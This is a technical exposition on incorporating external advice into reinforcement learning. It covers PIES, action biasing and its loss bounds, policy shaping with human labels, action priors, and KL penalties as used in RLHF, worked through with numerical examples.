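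In their 2006 experiments, the robot's performance depended heavily on which old policy it reused. The simulated robot had 100 steps to find a goal in an office of 24 by 21 squares, for a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.95, reaching the goal after 31 steps is worth about 0.2. When the robot reused a policy for a goal in the same room, its average discounted reward passed 0.15 within 100 episodes and settled near 0.2 after about 400. With a less similar policy, the average reached about 0.15. With either of two policies for very different goals, it stayed below 0.05, which was worse than learning from scratch.

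These averages count the reward the robot collected during training, when the old policy still chose the first actions of every episode. A robot that starts each episode by walking towards the wrong room will score badly even if it is learning good values. The low scores therefore show that bad guidance reduces reward while it is in use, but they do not show how well the robot would have done alone afterwards.

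In some tasks the designer cares more about the actions an agent takes during training than about how fast it learns. In *Probabilistic Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2018) used π-reuse to guide exploration in a simulated helicopter and a business-management problem. They report that the agents could avoid undesirable situations completely without learning a worse final policy.

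### PIES: a separate value function for the advice

Action biasing treats H as a complete verdict on an action. An advisor may instead mean each number as a reward for one step, to be added to later ones. Policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), which Behboudian and colleagues proposed after finding the fault in dynamic potential-based advice, is built for advice of this second kind. The agent learns Q from the environment reward by Sarsa and, alongside it, a second value function, Q_H, which estimates the discounted sum of future advice:

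Q_H(s, a) ← Q_H(s, a) + α_H (h + γQ_H(s′, a′) − Q_H(s, a)).

Here h is the advice for the step just taken, and each function has its own learning rate. (Behboudian and colleagues store the second function with its sign reversed and subtract it, which comes to the same thing.) The agent then chooses

a = argmaxₐ (Q(s, a) + ξQ_H(s, a)).

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. If C is 5, the weight is 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 in the first five episodes and zero from the sixth. Once the weight is zero, the agent is an ordinary Sarsa agent with a head start, and it converges to the best policy under the usual conditions, which include continued exploration. If the designer has also reduced random exploration to zero by then, the agent may never learn what it missed earlier.

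Behboudian and colleagues tested PIES on the two-by-two grid where dynamic potential-based advice had failed. The PIES agents still found the shortest path when the advisor rewarded moves away from the goal. They learned faster than agents without advice when it rewarded moves towards the goal, though the grid is so easy that there was little to gain. Good advice also made PIES agents learn faster than plain Sarsa agents on the 20 by 20 grid and cart-pole, which left more room for improvement. PIES also did better than the corrected form of dynamic potential-based advice.

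Behboudian and colleagues tuned the speed of fading to the quality of the advice, which qualifies their result with bad advice. On the small grid they tried values of 5, 10, 20 and 50 for C and kept the one with the best learning curve, which was 5 for bad advice and 50 for good advice. Bad advice therefore stopped influencing the agent after 5 episodes, and good advice after 50. A designer who doesn't know how good the advice is cannot make this choice in advance. If exploration continues, any finite C eventually leads to the same policy, but the experiment doesn't show that one setting can both exploit good advice and recover quickly from bad advice. On the two larger tasks they tested only good advice, with C at 100 and 200.

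Another reason the small grid was an easy test is that its discount factor was 0.3, which gave advice two steps ahead only 9 per cent of its full weight. PIES differs from action biasing mainly in that it adds up future advice, and future advice carried little weight here.

*Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) similarly criticizes the fixed schedule because it can waste computation and experience on bad advice and give good advice too little time. Its remedy is a rule that sets the advice's weight during learning.

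Help can also fade while the agent still needs it. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* tested an exploration bonus that faded on the PIES schedule and reached zero exactly halfway through training. The agent did well at first, but its performance dropped rapidly as the halfway point approached and never recovered. This modified version of PIES applied the schedule to the size of the bonus, so the test is better evidence about fading than about keeping advice out of the reward. An exploration bonus may also be harder to withdraw than ordinary advice, because an agent that has seldom found any reward has learned little from R to replace the bonus.

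### Three tasks at a fixed weight

The differences between these methods are easier to see if β stays constant, because once the advice fades, they all leave the agent with only R. In go/stay, a mistaken advisor gives a signal of 1 for staying and 0 for going. Two variations on that task keep the discount factor at 0.9 but change where the advice applies.

In the first variation, the agent can choose "go" in the starting state, which earns 10 and ends the task, or take a door to a side room. The room has no exit and no reward, but the advisor gives every action inside it a signal of 1. The advisor praises neither choice in the starting state.

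In the second, the agent can finish at once for a reward of 10, or take a detour to another state and finish from there for the same reward. The detour is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 because the reward comes one step later. The advice is potential-based, with a potential of 2 for the detour state and 0 for the starting state and the end of the task. This gives a signal of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for taking the detour, −2 for finishing from the detour state, and 0 for finishing at once.

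The table shows when each method leads the agent to the wrong choice. The action-biasing agent uses Q-learning and has correct values. For PIES, β is the weight ξ times the scale of the advice, since ξ never exceeds 1.

| Task | Added reward | Action biasing | PIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go/stay | β above 1 | β above 1 | β above 1 |
| Side room | β above 1.11 | never | β above 1.11 |
| Detour | never | β above 0.56 | never |

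In go/stay, added reward and action biasing have the same threshold, but only the added-reward agent has inflated values to unlearn once β falls below 1. The action-biasing agent keeps its correct values only because it uses Q-learning. A Sarsa agent with the same bias lowers its value for staying each time it stays and plans to stay again. With β at 2 and a learning rate of 1, the value falls from 9 to 8.1 and then to 7.29. The biased total is then 9.29, which is less than 10, so the agent decides to go. That decision returns the value of its last "stay" to 9, and the cycle repeats in the next episode. The agent stays three times in every episode and earns 7.29. This is more than the Q-learning agent earns, because that agent never goes, but the Sarsa agent's values keep changing.

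The two methods behave differently in the side room. When advice is added to the reward, the endless praise inside is worth 10β, as in go/stay, and entering is worth 9β. If 9β exceeds 10, the agent enters and never earns any task reward. An action-biasing agent compares 10 for going with 0 for entering, with no bonus on either. If it enters by accident, the praise inside doesn't affect its choice, because every action there gets the same amount. The same is true in any state where the advisor praises all actions equally.

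PIES fails here because Q_H passes credit for the praise back to the door, just as a reward would. If the two learning rates are equal, ξ is constant and both functions start at zero, a PIES agent behaves identically to a Sarsa agent that learns from R + ξH. Adding ξ times the update for Q_H to the update for Q changes the total Q + ξQ_H exactly as the Sarsa agent's values change, and both agents choose actions by that total. A PIES agent is therefore protected by the fading of ξ and the separate storage of Q and Q_H, and not simply by keeping the reward function intact. Storing the two separately lets the agent discount all its past advice at once when ξ falls.

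The detour reverses the order. An added-reward agent at β = 1 receives 1.8 for taking the detour but loses 2 when it goes from there, so the detour is worth 1.8 + 0.9 × (10 − 2) = 9, as before. PIES adds up the same bonus and loss, and they cancel. The action-biasing agent uses only the present signal, so it compares 10 for going at once with 9 + 1.8 = 10.8 for the detour, and takes the detour. A designer who has written advice as a difference of potentials should therefore add it to the reward. If the numbers are judgements of whole actions, as Knox and Stone take human feedback to be, action biasing fits them better.

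### How much a standing bias can cost

How much the agent can lose at a fixed weight depends on the size of the signal. Suppose an action-biasing agent knows Q\* exactly. In state s the best action is a\*, but the agent chooses b. It does so only if b has at least as high a biased total:

Q\*(s, a\*) + βH(s, a\*) ≤ Q\*(s, b) + βH(s, b).

Rearranging gives

Q\*(s, a\*) − Q\*(s, b) ≤ β(H(s, b) − H(s, a\*)) ≤ βΔ,

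where Δ is the largest spread of H within any one state, meaning the highest signal in the state minus the lowest. This is the argument behind the bound that Bianchi and colleagues prove. They state it as ξ times the difference between the highest and lowest H anywhere, although their proof compares signals only within a single state and so supports the tighter figure.

Their bound covers one wrong choice, followed by perfect behaviour. A biased agent may choose wrongly again on the next turn. A short derivation extends the bound to the whole loss. Write V\*(s) for the value of behaving optimally from s, and V^π(s) for the value of following the biased policy. Then

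V\*(s) − V^π(s) = [Q\*(s, a\*) − Q\*(s, b)] + γE[V\*(s′) − V^π(s′)].

The first bracket is the cost of the present choice, and the second term is the cost of all later ones. Applying the same equation to s′, then to the state after it, turns the whole loss into a discounted sum of the costs of single choices, taken along the path that the biased agent follows. This identity is a form of the performance-difference lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning. Since no single choice costs more than βΔ, the total loss is at most

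βΔ(1 + γ + γ² + …) = βΔ/(1 − γ).

The go/stay task shows that the extra factor is necessary. Δ is 1, so when β is just above 1, the single-choice bound is just over 1, which is correct for the gap between going now and going one step later. But the agent stays forever and loses all 10. The full bound, 10β, is just over 10, so it holds and is nearly tight. Bianchi and colleagues define their loss in terms of the value of the policy that the heuristic indicates. Their bound would be false in this task if that loss were read as the loss from following the policy throughout.

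Their formula for H makes the bound much weaker, even for a single choice. The bonus grows as large as necessary, so they can limit it only by the largest possible gap between two action values, and the bound becomes ξ((r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ) + η). At full weight, almost any loss that the rewards make possible falls within this bound.

The bound on total loss also assumes that the learned values are exact. If each value may be wrong by up to e, the loss from a single choice can reach βΔ + 2e, and the total loss can reach (βΔ + 2e)/(1 − γ). Early in learning, 2e is usually larger than βΔ, which is why even a flawed advisor can help.

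A similar bound holds when advice is added to the reward. Let π′ be the best policy for R + βH. Under R + βH, π′ scores at least as high as the best policy for R alone, so any environment reward it loses relative to that policy must be offset by additional weighted advice. Let D be the difference between the highest and lowest values of H over all states and actions, counting the end of the task as 0. The discounted advice collected by two policies can then differ by at most D/(1 − γ), so the loss in environment reward is at most βD/(1 − γ).

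The two bounds differ only in the spread they use, and Δ is never larger than D. In the side room Δ is 0, so action biasing can't cause any loss, while D is 1, which makes the second bound large enough that the agent could lose everything. But a smaller bound doesn't mean a smaller loss in every task. For the detour at β = 1, the bound is 18 for action biasing and 38 for added reward, yet action biasing loses 1 and added reward loses nothing. The second bound doesn't include the cancellation that makes potential-based advice safe.

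The possible loss from control sharing doesn't depend on the size of H. If the agent otherwise chooses perfectly, its average loss per turn is at most β times the largest gap in value between an advised action and the best one, and dividing this by 1 − γ again bounds the total loss. The designer can reduce this risk only by making the agent follow the advisor less often. With signals between 0 and 1 and β at 0.1, an action-biasing agent with correct values rejects any advised action worth over 0.1 less than the best one, while a control-sharing agent follows its advisor on a tenth of its turns, even if the advised action is worth 100 less.

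## Reading feedback as labels on actions

Action biasing and control sharing both require the designer to choose β, and the advice itself gives little indication of how large it should be. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) proposed calculating the weight from the advisor's accuracy. In its algorithm, Advise, a person watches the agent and presses "right" or "wrong" after an action. The agent treats each press as a noisy label for whether that action was the best one in that state.

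C is the probability that a label is correct. An advisor with a C of 0.8 calls the best action "right" four times in five, and calls any other action "wrong" four times in five. Griffith and colleagues assume that the advisor knows the right answer and that errors come from noise between what the advisor means and what the agent receives. They also assume that each label refers to the action just taken, and leave late responses to future work. *The Actor-Advisor* (2019) points out that labels cannot stop the agent from making a harmful mistake the first time, because they come after the action.

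Later authors use "policy shaping" more loosely. *Teaching RL Agents to Act Better* (2025) uses it for an extra training term that pulls the policy towards actions suggested by a vision-language model. The term switches off after a fixed number of steps and does not include an estimate of the advisor's accuracy.

### From labels to a feedback policy

Suppose an action has received u "right" labels and v "wrong" ones. If it is the best action, these labels have a probability proportional to Cᵘ(1 − C)ᵛ. If it is not, the two exponents change places. If both cases were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

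P(best) = Cᵘ(1 − C)ᵛ / (Cᵘ(1 − C)ᵛ + Cᵛ(1 − C)ᵘ) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

Here Δ is the net count, u − v, not the spread of H used in the bounds on action biasing. Seven "right" labels and five "wrong" ones count the same as two "right" labels. At C = 0.8, a net count of 1 gives a probability of 0.8, a count of 2 gives 0.94, and a count of −1 gives 0.2. An action without labels has a probability of 0.5.

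This formula treats each action separately, so several actions in a state can be best. Griffith and colleagues then assume that the advisor has exactly one best action in mind for each state, which turns a "right" for one action into evidence against all the others. To find the probability that action a is the one, they multiply the probability of its labels if it is best by the probability of every other action's labels if those actions are not. After the common factors cancel, the result is the feedback policy:

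π_F(s, a) ∝ C^Δ(s, a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ(s, j) over all other actions j).

If three actions have net counts of −1, 2 and 0, and C is 0.8, the first action gets 0.8⁻¹ × 0.2² = 0.05, the second gets 0.8² × 0.2⁻¹ = 3.2, and the third gets 0.8⁰ × 0.2¹ = 0.2. Dividing by their total of 3.45 gives probabilities of about 0.01, 0.93 and 0.06. The third action has no labels, but its probability falls from a third to 0.06 because the labels favour the second.

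Many states have two equally good actions, which breaks the assumption that each state has only one best action. In their simulated games, Griffith and colleagues kept the assumption true by subtracting 10 points from the reward for any extra best action, which changed the task to suit the method. One reviewer called the assumption too strong. In the reply printed with NIPS's reviews of *Policy Shaping*, Griffith and colleagues say that an advisor who labels several actions as right will still raise all of them above the rest, but more slowly. The formula supports this, since the net counts of all the approved actions keep rising. But if an advisor recognises only one of two good actions, the labels will suppress the other.

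### Multiplying the two policies

The agent's own policy, π_R, comes from Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a probability distribution over each action's value instead of a single estimate. The distribution narrows with experience. To choose an action, the agent repeatedly draws a random value from each action's distribution and notes which action's value is highest. An action that comes out highest in half the rounds has a 0.5 probability of being best.

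Advise multiplies the two policies and rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1:

π ∝ π_R × π_F.

Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) derive this product from Bayes' rule in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*. It holds if every action is equally likely to be the best before any evidence is seen, and if the labels and the agent's experience are independent given which action is best.

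Suppose the agent's own probabilities for the three actions are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| | First action | Second action | Third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own policy | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Feedback policy | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| Product, rescaled | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| Equal-weight average | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

An average would leave the first action with about a quarter of the probability, although the labels almost rule it out. The two rules also differ when the advice contains no information. At C = 0.5, the feedback policy gives each action a probability of one third, so the product is the agent's own policy. The average would move the agent's policy closer to uniform, to 0.42, 0.32 and 0.27.

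Another reviewer objected that multiplication gives both sources equal weight even if one is less reliable. The objection fails for the advisor, because a low C flattens the feedback policy. It is stronger for the agent's own policy, because Bayesian Q-learning tends to become certain too quickly. If an action never comes out highest in the draws, its π_R is zero, and no number of labels can then make the agent choose it. Griffith and colleagues added an exploration parameter to counter the early certainty, but they tuned it by hand, which Advise
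 avoids only for the advice.

### Advise as an action bias

The feedback policy has a simpler form. Let S be the sum of the net counts of all actions in the state. The exponent of (1 − C) is then S − Δ(s, a), so

π_F(s, a) ∝ (1 − C)^S × (C / (1 − C))^Δ(s, a).

The first factor is the same for every action and drops out when the probabilities are rescaled. Erskine and colleagues write the feedback policy in this shorter form. In logarithms, the combined policy is

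log π(s, a) = log π_R(s, a) + Δ(s, a) × log(C / (1 − C)) + constant.

Each net "right" therefore multiplies an action's odds against any other action by C/(1 − C), which is 4 when C is 0.8. The factors in the example are 1/4, 16 and 1, which give the same probabilities as before.

If the agent's own policy is a softmax, its log-probabilities are Q/τ plus a constant, where τ is a temperature that makes choices more random as it rises. The combined agent then chooses by a softmax over

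Q(s, a) + τ log(C / (1 − C)) × Δ(s, a).

This is action biasing with the net count as H and τ log(C/(1 − C)) as β. At τ = 1, the weight is 0 for C = 0.5, 0.41 for 0.6, 1.39 for 0.8 and 4.60 for 0.99. Below 0.5, the weight is negative and the agent does the opposite of what the advisor recommends. So, as Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021) note in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, an advisor who is always wrong is as helpful as one who is always right, provided the agent knows the advisor is always wrong. If the agent has a poor estimate of C, it gives the advisor's labels the wrong weight.

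The equivalence also helps settle a dispute from the reviews. One reviewer said that Advise converts labels into values by counting them. Griffith and colleagues answered that Δ never enters the values the agent learns. Both points are correct, because Δ acts as a value only when the agent chooses an action.

Advise still differs from action biasing with a TAMER model. When a person repeats the same judgement, the TAMER model's prediction stays about the same size, but the bonus in Advise grows with each repetition and can eventually outweigh any fixed gap between two actions' values.

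### When repeated labels mislead

Griffith and colleagues claim that if feedback keeps coming and C is not 0.5, the labels should eventually be enough for the agent to choose the optimal policy with probability 1.0. This is sound if the errors are independent. If C is 0.8, the net count rises by 0.6 on average with each label on the best action and falls by 0.6 on average with each label on any other. The agent also tends to recover from early mistakes. If a mistaken "wrong" label turns it away from the best action, the other actions it takes collect "wrong" labels until it returns. The agent's estimate of C doesn't have to be exact, but it must be on the same side of 0.5 as the true value. An agent that assumes C is above 0.5 therefore needs an advisor who is right more often than wrong.

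The argument fails if the advisor keeps making the same mistake in the same situation. Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz argue in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback* that real errors often follow this pattern. A person who doesn't understand a robot arm's joint limits will approve of impossible movements near those limits but judge well elsewhere. A camera system may recognise separate objects reliably but fail whenever two are close together.

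Suppose an advisor is right in 80 per cent of states and always wrong in the rest. If the states come up equally often, the average accuracy is 0.8, so the agent sets C to 0.8 everywhere. In the states where the advisor is wrong, the agent then treats each repeat of the same mistake as independent evidence. Five net "right" labels for a wrong action multiply the agent's odds that the action is right by 4⁵, or 1,024.

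In the go/stay task, a softmax agent with a temperature of 1 and correct values of 10 for going and 9 for staying prefers going by odds of 2.7 to 1. Five mistaken "right" labels for staying shift the odds to 377 to 1 in favour of staying, and the agent's average return falls from about 9.6 to about 0.26. A Q-learner's values remain correct, but its behaviour no longer follows them. Advise has no rule that makes old labels fade. This is an inference from the formula, not an experimental result. Griffith and colleagues used a simulated advisor that made random errors.

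An agent that uses Bayesian Q-learning has a better chance of recovering, because its own policy becomes more certain with experience. If the advisor stops after five labels, enough experience of both actions will outweigh them. But the labels make the agent less likely to try going, so it gains this experience slowly. An advisor who keeps praising staying can add evidence as fast as the agent gains experience.

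Good trainers can cause a similar problem. One NIPS reviewer described how psychologists teach a rat to pull a chain by rewarding it first for coming near the chain, then only for touching it, and finally only for pulling it. Griffith and colleagues replied that once such feedback subsides, the agent's own learned policy should produce the right behaviour. But the net count doesn't fall when the trainer stops giving feedback, so old praise for standing near the chain continues to bias the agent until "wrong" labels cancel it or the agent's own evidence outweighs it.

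Kessler Faulkner and colleagues tested policy shaping with errors of this kind. A simulated agent had to place four objects in one bin and two in another, and its critic always gave wrong feedback in a randomly chosen share of the states, from none to all. They added a filter, REPaIR, that looks up the highest total reward of any episode in which the agent received a given label for a given action. The filter keeps the label if it fits that total, reverses it if the two clearly conflict, and discards it otherwise. At all six error levels, policy shaping with the filter did at least as well as it did without the filter at most of the mismatched fixed values of C. The filter relies on the environment reward being correct.

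### Labels from 26 people

In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues replaced the simulated advisor with 26 volunteers, who watched recorded games of Pac-Man and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. Everyone judged the same moves, so differences in the results came from the labels and not from what each person saw. The labels then stayed fixed while Q-learning agents that chose actions by softmax played 1,000 games.

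Cederborg and colleagues set C to 0.7, dropped the assumption of one best action, and multiplied the agent's policy by the separate probability for each action. The change matters when an advisor is wrong. An unlabelled action has a factor of 0.5 and a much-praised one has a factor close to 1, so praise can at most double an action's odds against an unlabelled one. With five mistaken "right" labels for staying at C = 0.8, the go/stay agent would still go 58 per cent of the time. Criticism has no such limit. Five mistaken "wrong" labels on the best action would divide its odds against an unlabelled one by about 512.

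The table gives the average score over the 1,000 games on two boards. The "one-policy program" had only one winning strategy and labelled every action that departed from it as wrong.

| Source of labels | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| One-policy program | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instruction about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
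| People told that silence means "bad" | 459 | 410 |

Cederborg and colleagues had expected the program to teach better than the people, but they found that it had marked moves from other winning strategies as bad, while people could approve of several ways to win. An advisor that approves only one best action can therefore be worse than a less consistent one that accepts alternatives. This result concerns only learning speed, since Q-learning eventually solved both boards under every condition. Cederborg and colleagues also computed the confidence intervals as if the 30 runs with each person's labels were separate samples, so the intervals describe these 26 people better than people in general.

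The volunteers left about 30 per cent of the moves unlabelled, so the agent has to interpret silence. Counting it as "right" improved learning on both boards, even with labels from people who had been told that silence would mean "bad". People may stay silent when they are satisfied, but the improvement could also arise because the recorded moves were better than random ones. An agent that received "right" for every recorded move did better than one that received "wrong" for every move, and that comparison doesn't depend on what the volunteers thought. Cederborg and colleagues say that tasks with a different balance of good and bad moves would be needed to separate the two explanations.

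The instructions also changed the labels. People told that silence meant "good" gave less useful labels than they had given earlier for the same moves. The experimenters mirrored the moves left to right so that the videos would look new. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) cite this result in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* when they warn that feedback varies with the task, the trainer and the instructions. A value of C measured under one set of instructions may not hold under another.

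### Deep Policy Shaping

Advise counts labels separately for each state and action. In a task with continuous states, such as the joint angles of a robot arm, the agent almost never returns to exactly the same state, so nearly every count is zero and the labels have almost no effect. *Extending Policy Shaping to Continuous State Spaces (Student Abstract)* (Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, 2021) replaces the counts with a neural network that estimates the probability that each action is optimal in any given state. Like the method of Cederborg and colleagues, it allows a state to have several good actions. The network's output is multiplied by the agent's own policy.

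They built C into the network's training. If the network gives an action a probability y, a "right" label should appear with probability

yC + (1 − y)(1 − C),

and training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability of the label that did appear. Suppose y is 0.9, C is 0.8 and the advisor presses "wrong". That label had a probability of 0.26, which gives a loss of 1.35. Without an allowance for mistakes, the loss would be 2.30. As y approaches 1 the ordinary loss grows without limit, while this one never exceeds 1.61, so a single contradictory label has less power to change a confident estimate.

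The loss formula implies that this training treats repeated labels differently from Advise. Suppose an action receives 13 "right" labels out of 20 at C = 0.8. Advise uses the net count of 6 and gives a probability of 0.9998. The network fits the proportion, 65 per cent, for which the best y is 0.75. But after a single "right" label, the best y is 1, while Advise gives 0.8. The network's estimates can therefore be far too extreme where it has little data.

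*Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, a longer account by the same three researchers, acknowledges this risk of overfitting and limits it by fading the advice. The program confines every output to a band around 0.5 that shrinks at each step. At the fastest rate they tried, the band narrows to between 0.25 and 0.75 after about 23,000 steps, so the advice can then change the odds between two actions by a factor of at most 3. This removes the problem of permanent labels, but the designer must choose a fading schedule, as in PIES.

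The researchers tested the method on a simulated two-joint arm that had to reach a target. A previously trained network labelled actions for the first 10,000 steps, and some of its labels were flipped at random. Results were averaged over 100 random settings of the learning rate, the speed of fading and one other parameter. With every label correct, total reward during training was 16 per cent higher than for the same learner without advice. It was 4 per cent higher with 75 per cent of labels correct and 2 per cent lower with 60 per cent correct, but neither of these differences was statistically significant. In every test, C matched the true share of correct labels and the errors were spread evenly over all states, so the experiments did not test an advisor who is consistently wrong in particular states.

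## Action priors, and when a prior is a reward in disguise

Advise turns labels into a probability for each action. An advisor can also supply such probabilities before the agent starts learning. An action prior, written π₀, is a probability distribution over the actions in each state. The agent can start from this distribution or be penalized for departing from it. The prior can come from policies the agent learned in earlier tasks or from a person's knowledge. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), which is about agents that carry out tasks on websites, adds language models as a source.

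*Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* describes using a prior to guide exploration and to constrain the solution. Designers can also use a prior to delete actions. Researchers usually describe a penalty for leaving the prior as a constraint on the policy. But if the agent's return includes that penalty, the prior has become part of the reward.

### Exploring with a prior, and deleting actions

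In *What good are actions*, Rosman and Ramamoorthy (2012) learned priors from tasks the agent had already solved and used them to steer exploration away from less useful actions. *Learning Domain Abstractions for Long Lived Robots* (Rosman, 2014) gives the full method. The tasks share their states, actions and transitions but differ in rewards and starting states. For each state, the program counts how many of the earlier optimal policies select each action, and adds a small starting count to every action.

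Suppose a robot faces an obstacle, and turning left was best in three earlier tasks and turning right in two. If each direction starts with a count of 1, the counts are now 4 for left, 3 for right, and 1 each for forward and back. The program draws its probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution (a distribution over sets of probabilities) with these counts, so the probabilities average 44, 33, 11 and 11 per cent. Rosman recommends a larger starting count, which keeps the prior closer to uniform, when there are few earlier tasks or the coming ones are varied.

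The agent is an ordinary ε-greedy Q-learner, except that it draws its exploratory actions from the prior instead of choosing them uniformly. A bad prior therefore slows learning. Suppose the go/stay agent has an ε of 0.1, starts with both values at zero and stays whenever they tie. With uniform exploration, it first tries going after 20 turns on average. With a prior of 0.01 on "go", it takes 1,000 turns on average. After that trial, "go" has the higher value and the agent chooses it on every greedy turn.

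Rosman decided against turning the counts into probabilities with a softmax because it would enlarge small differences between large counts too much. Counts of 20 and 15 give probabilities of 57 and 43 per cent as proportions, but 99.3 and 0.7 per cent under a softmax. Advise does put its counts in an exponent, but its labels all concern the same task, while Rosman's counts come from tasks with different best actions.

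A prior can also justify deleting actions. Rosman computed priors from 50 random navigation tasks in each of two small mazes. Only 55 per cent of the available moves in one maze, and 63 per cent in the other, appeared in any of the optimal policies. Deleting the rest would spare the agent many collisions with walls, and deleting moves that a game's rules forbid has no downside. But if the designer deletes "go" by mistake, the agent will always stay, and experience can't correct the error.

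*Learning Transferable Domain Priors for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a method between steering the agent's choices and deleting actions. The program learns a prior about which actions have been consistently undesirable. When the agent proposes one of them, the program blocks it with high probability and substitutes an action that the prior rates as at least average. The proposed action still gets through occasionally, so the agent can learn if the prior was wrong.

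### The penalty for leaving a reference policy

In the penalised version, the prior serves as a reference policy and the agent maximises

J(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ (rₜ − α KL(π ‖ π₀))],

where the program computes the last term in the state the agent occupies at time t. Here α is the strength of the penalty, not the learning rate. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σₐ π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a)).

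For each action, the ratio π(a)/π₀(a) is how many times more likely the agent is to take it than the reference is. The divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the actions the agent takes. It is zero if the two policies are the same and positive otherwise. If the reference gives "go" a probability of 0.01 and "stay" 0.99, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6, for an agent that always goes and about 0.01 for one that always stays.

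For a single choice with known values Q(a), the best policy has a simple form. Define

π\*(a) = π₀(a) exp(Q(a)/α) / Z,

where Z is the sum of the numerators, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives log π₀(a) = log π\*(a) − Q(a)/α + log Z. Substituting this into the penalised score Σₐ π(a)Q(a) − α KL(π ‖ π₀) makes the Q terms cancel and leaves

α log Z − α KL(π ‖ π\*).

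The agent cannot change the first term, and the second is zero only when π = π\*. So π\* is the best policy and α log Z is the best attainable score.

The resulting policy multiplies the prior odds between two actions by e raised to their difference in value divided by α. This is the same as a softmax over Q(a) + α log π₀(a) with a temperature of α. For a single choice, the penalty is therefore a form of action biasing, with log π₀ as the advice signal. But raising α both gives the prior more weight and makes the agent's choices more random, whereas action biasing with a softmax has a separate setting for each.

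### The reward term inside the penalty

The penalty differs from action biasing once the task has more than one step. Written out for the action the agent takes, the penalised reward is

r + α log π₀(a) − α log π(a).

The last term rewards the agent for acting unpredictably. The middle term is reward shaping with β = α and H = log π₀, so it also affects the values of earlier steps. In general it is not a difference of potentials, so the guarantee for potential-based shaping does not apply.

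Take go/stay with a prior of 0.01 on "go" and 0.99 on "stay". Staying returns the agent to the same choice, so if V is the best penalised value of the state, "stay" is worth 0.9V. Since the best score is α log Z,

V = α log(0.01 × exp(10/α) + 0.99 × exp(0.9V/α)).

At α = 1 the solution is V ≈ 6.16, so staying is worth about 5.5 and the agent goes 47 per cent of the time. The table compares this agent with a Q-learning agent that keeps the correct environment values of 10 and 9 and applies the same prior only when choosing an action.

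| α | Chance of going, prior at the moment of choice only | Chance of going, penalty in the return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 99.99% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 47% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 2.4% |

At α = 1, the penalised agent earns an average return of about 9.0, and the other agent earns about 2.2. The penalty helps because it lowers the value of staying from 9 to 5.5. An agent that stays now must either incur the penalty for leaving later or never collect the 10, and the penalised value accounts for this. The other agent compares 10 with 9 on every turn and ignores that the prior will bias it towards staying again on the next turn.

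The same property can do harm. Suppose an agent chooses between two doors, without discounting, and the prior gives each door equal probability. Behind the left door it can collect 10 or leave with nothing, but the prior gives collecting a probability of only 0.01. Behind the right door it receives 7 automatically. At α = 1, the penalised value of the left room is log(0.01 × e¹⁰ + 0.99), or about 5.4, so the agent takes the left door only 17 per cent of the time, even though the prior favours neither door. An agent that uses the prior only when choosing takes the left door 95 per cent of the time and then nearly always collects the 10.

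Whether a prior acts as a reward therefore depends on where the program subtracts the penalty. If the penalty appears only in the actor's update, and the critic learns from the environment reward alone, the prior stays on the policy channel. If the penalty is part of the reward the critic learns from, the agent has a new objective.

### A prior of zero

As α shrinks, the optimal policy under the penalty approaches the best policy for the environment, provided that π₀ is above zero for every action the best policy needs. Even if the prior on "go" is one in a million, the penalty for going is finite. At α = 0.1 it is about 1.4, and the optimal agent still goes almost every time.

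If an action's prior probability is zero, its logarithm is minus infinity. In the formula for π\*, the value term is multiplied by zero, so the agent never takes that action at any positive α, however large the reward. A zero in the reference therefore has the same effect as deleting the action. *SkillShift-Bench* separates deleting actions from weighting them by removing impossible actions beforehand and requiring the reference to give every remaining action a minimum probability.

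A positive prior also does not guarantee that the agent will find the optimum. If the prior gives "go" a probability of one in a million, an agent that starts by copying the prior will try "go" only about once in a million turns.

### The earlier model as the prior

Language-model training has made this penalty common. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, designers train a reward model to predict which of two texts a person prefers. They then train the language model to score well on the reward model, with a penalty for departing from an earlier version of itself. This objective comes from optimal control, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits Ziegler and colleagues with bringing it to language models in 2019.

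In practice, programs subtract the penalty from the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that programs estimate the penalty for each token (a word or piece of a word) as α(log π − log π₀), and usually add the reward model's score at the end of the text. If the new model gives a token a probability π of 0.5 and the old model gives it a probability π₀ of 0.05, the penalty is 2.3α.

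Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat a whole text as one action, so the one-step solution applies. They read this solution as Bayes' rule, with the earlier model as the prior, exp(r/α) as the evidence from the reward, and π\* as the posterior. Suppose the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and the earlier model writes one of two replies with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If the replies are inoffensive with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, multiplying prior by evidence at α = 1 gives 0.30 and 0.36, which rescale to 45 and 55 per cent. These are the probabilities of each reply given that the text is inoffensive. Halving α squares the evidence, which counts it twice, and gives 32 and 68 per cent.

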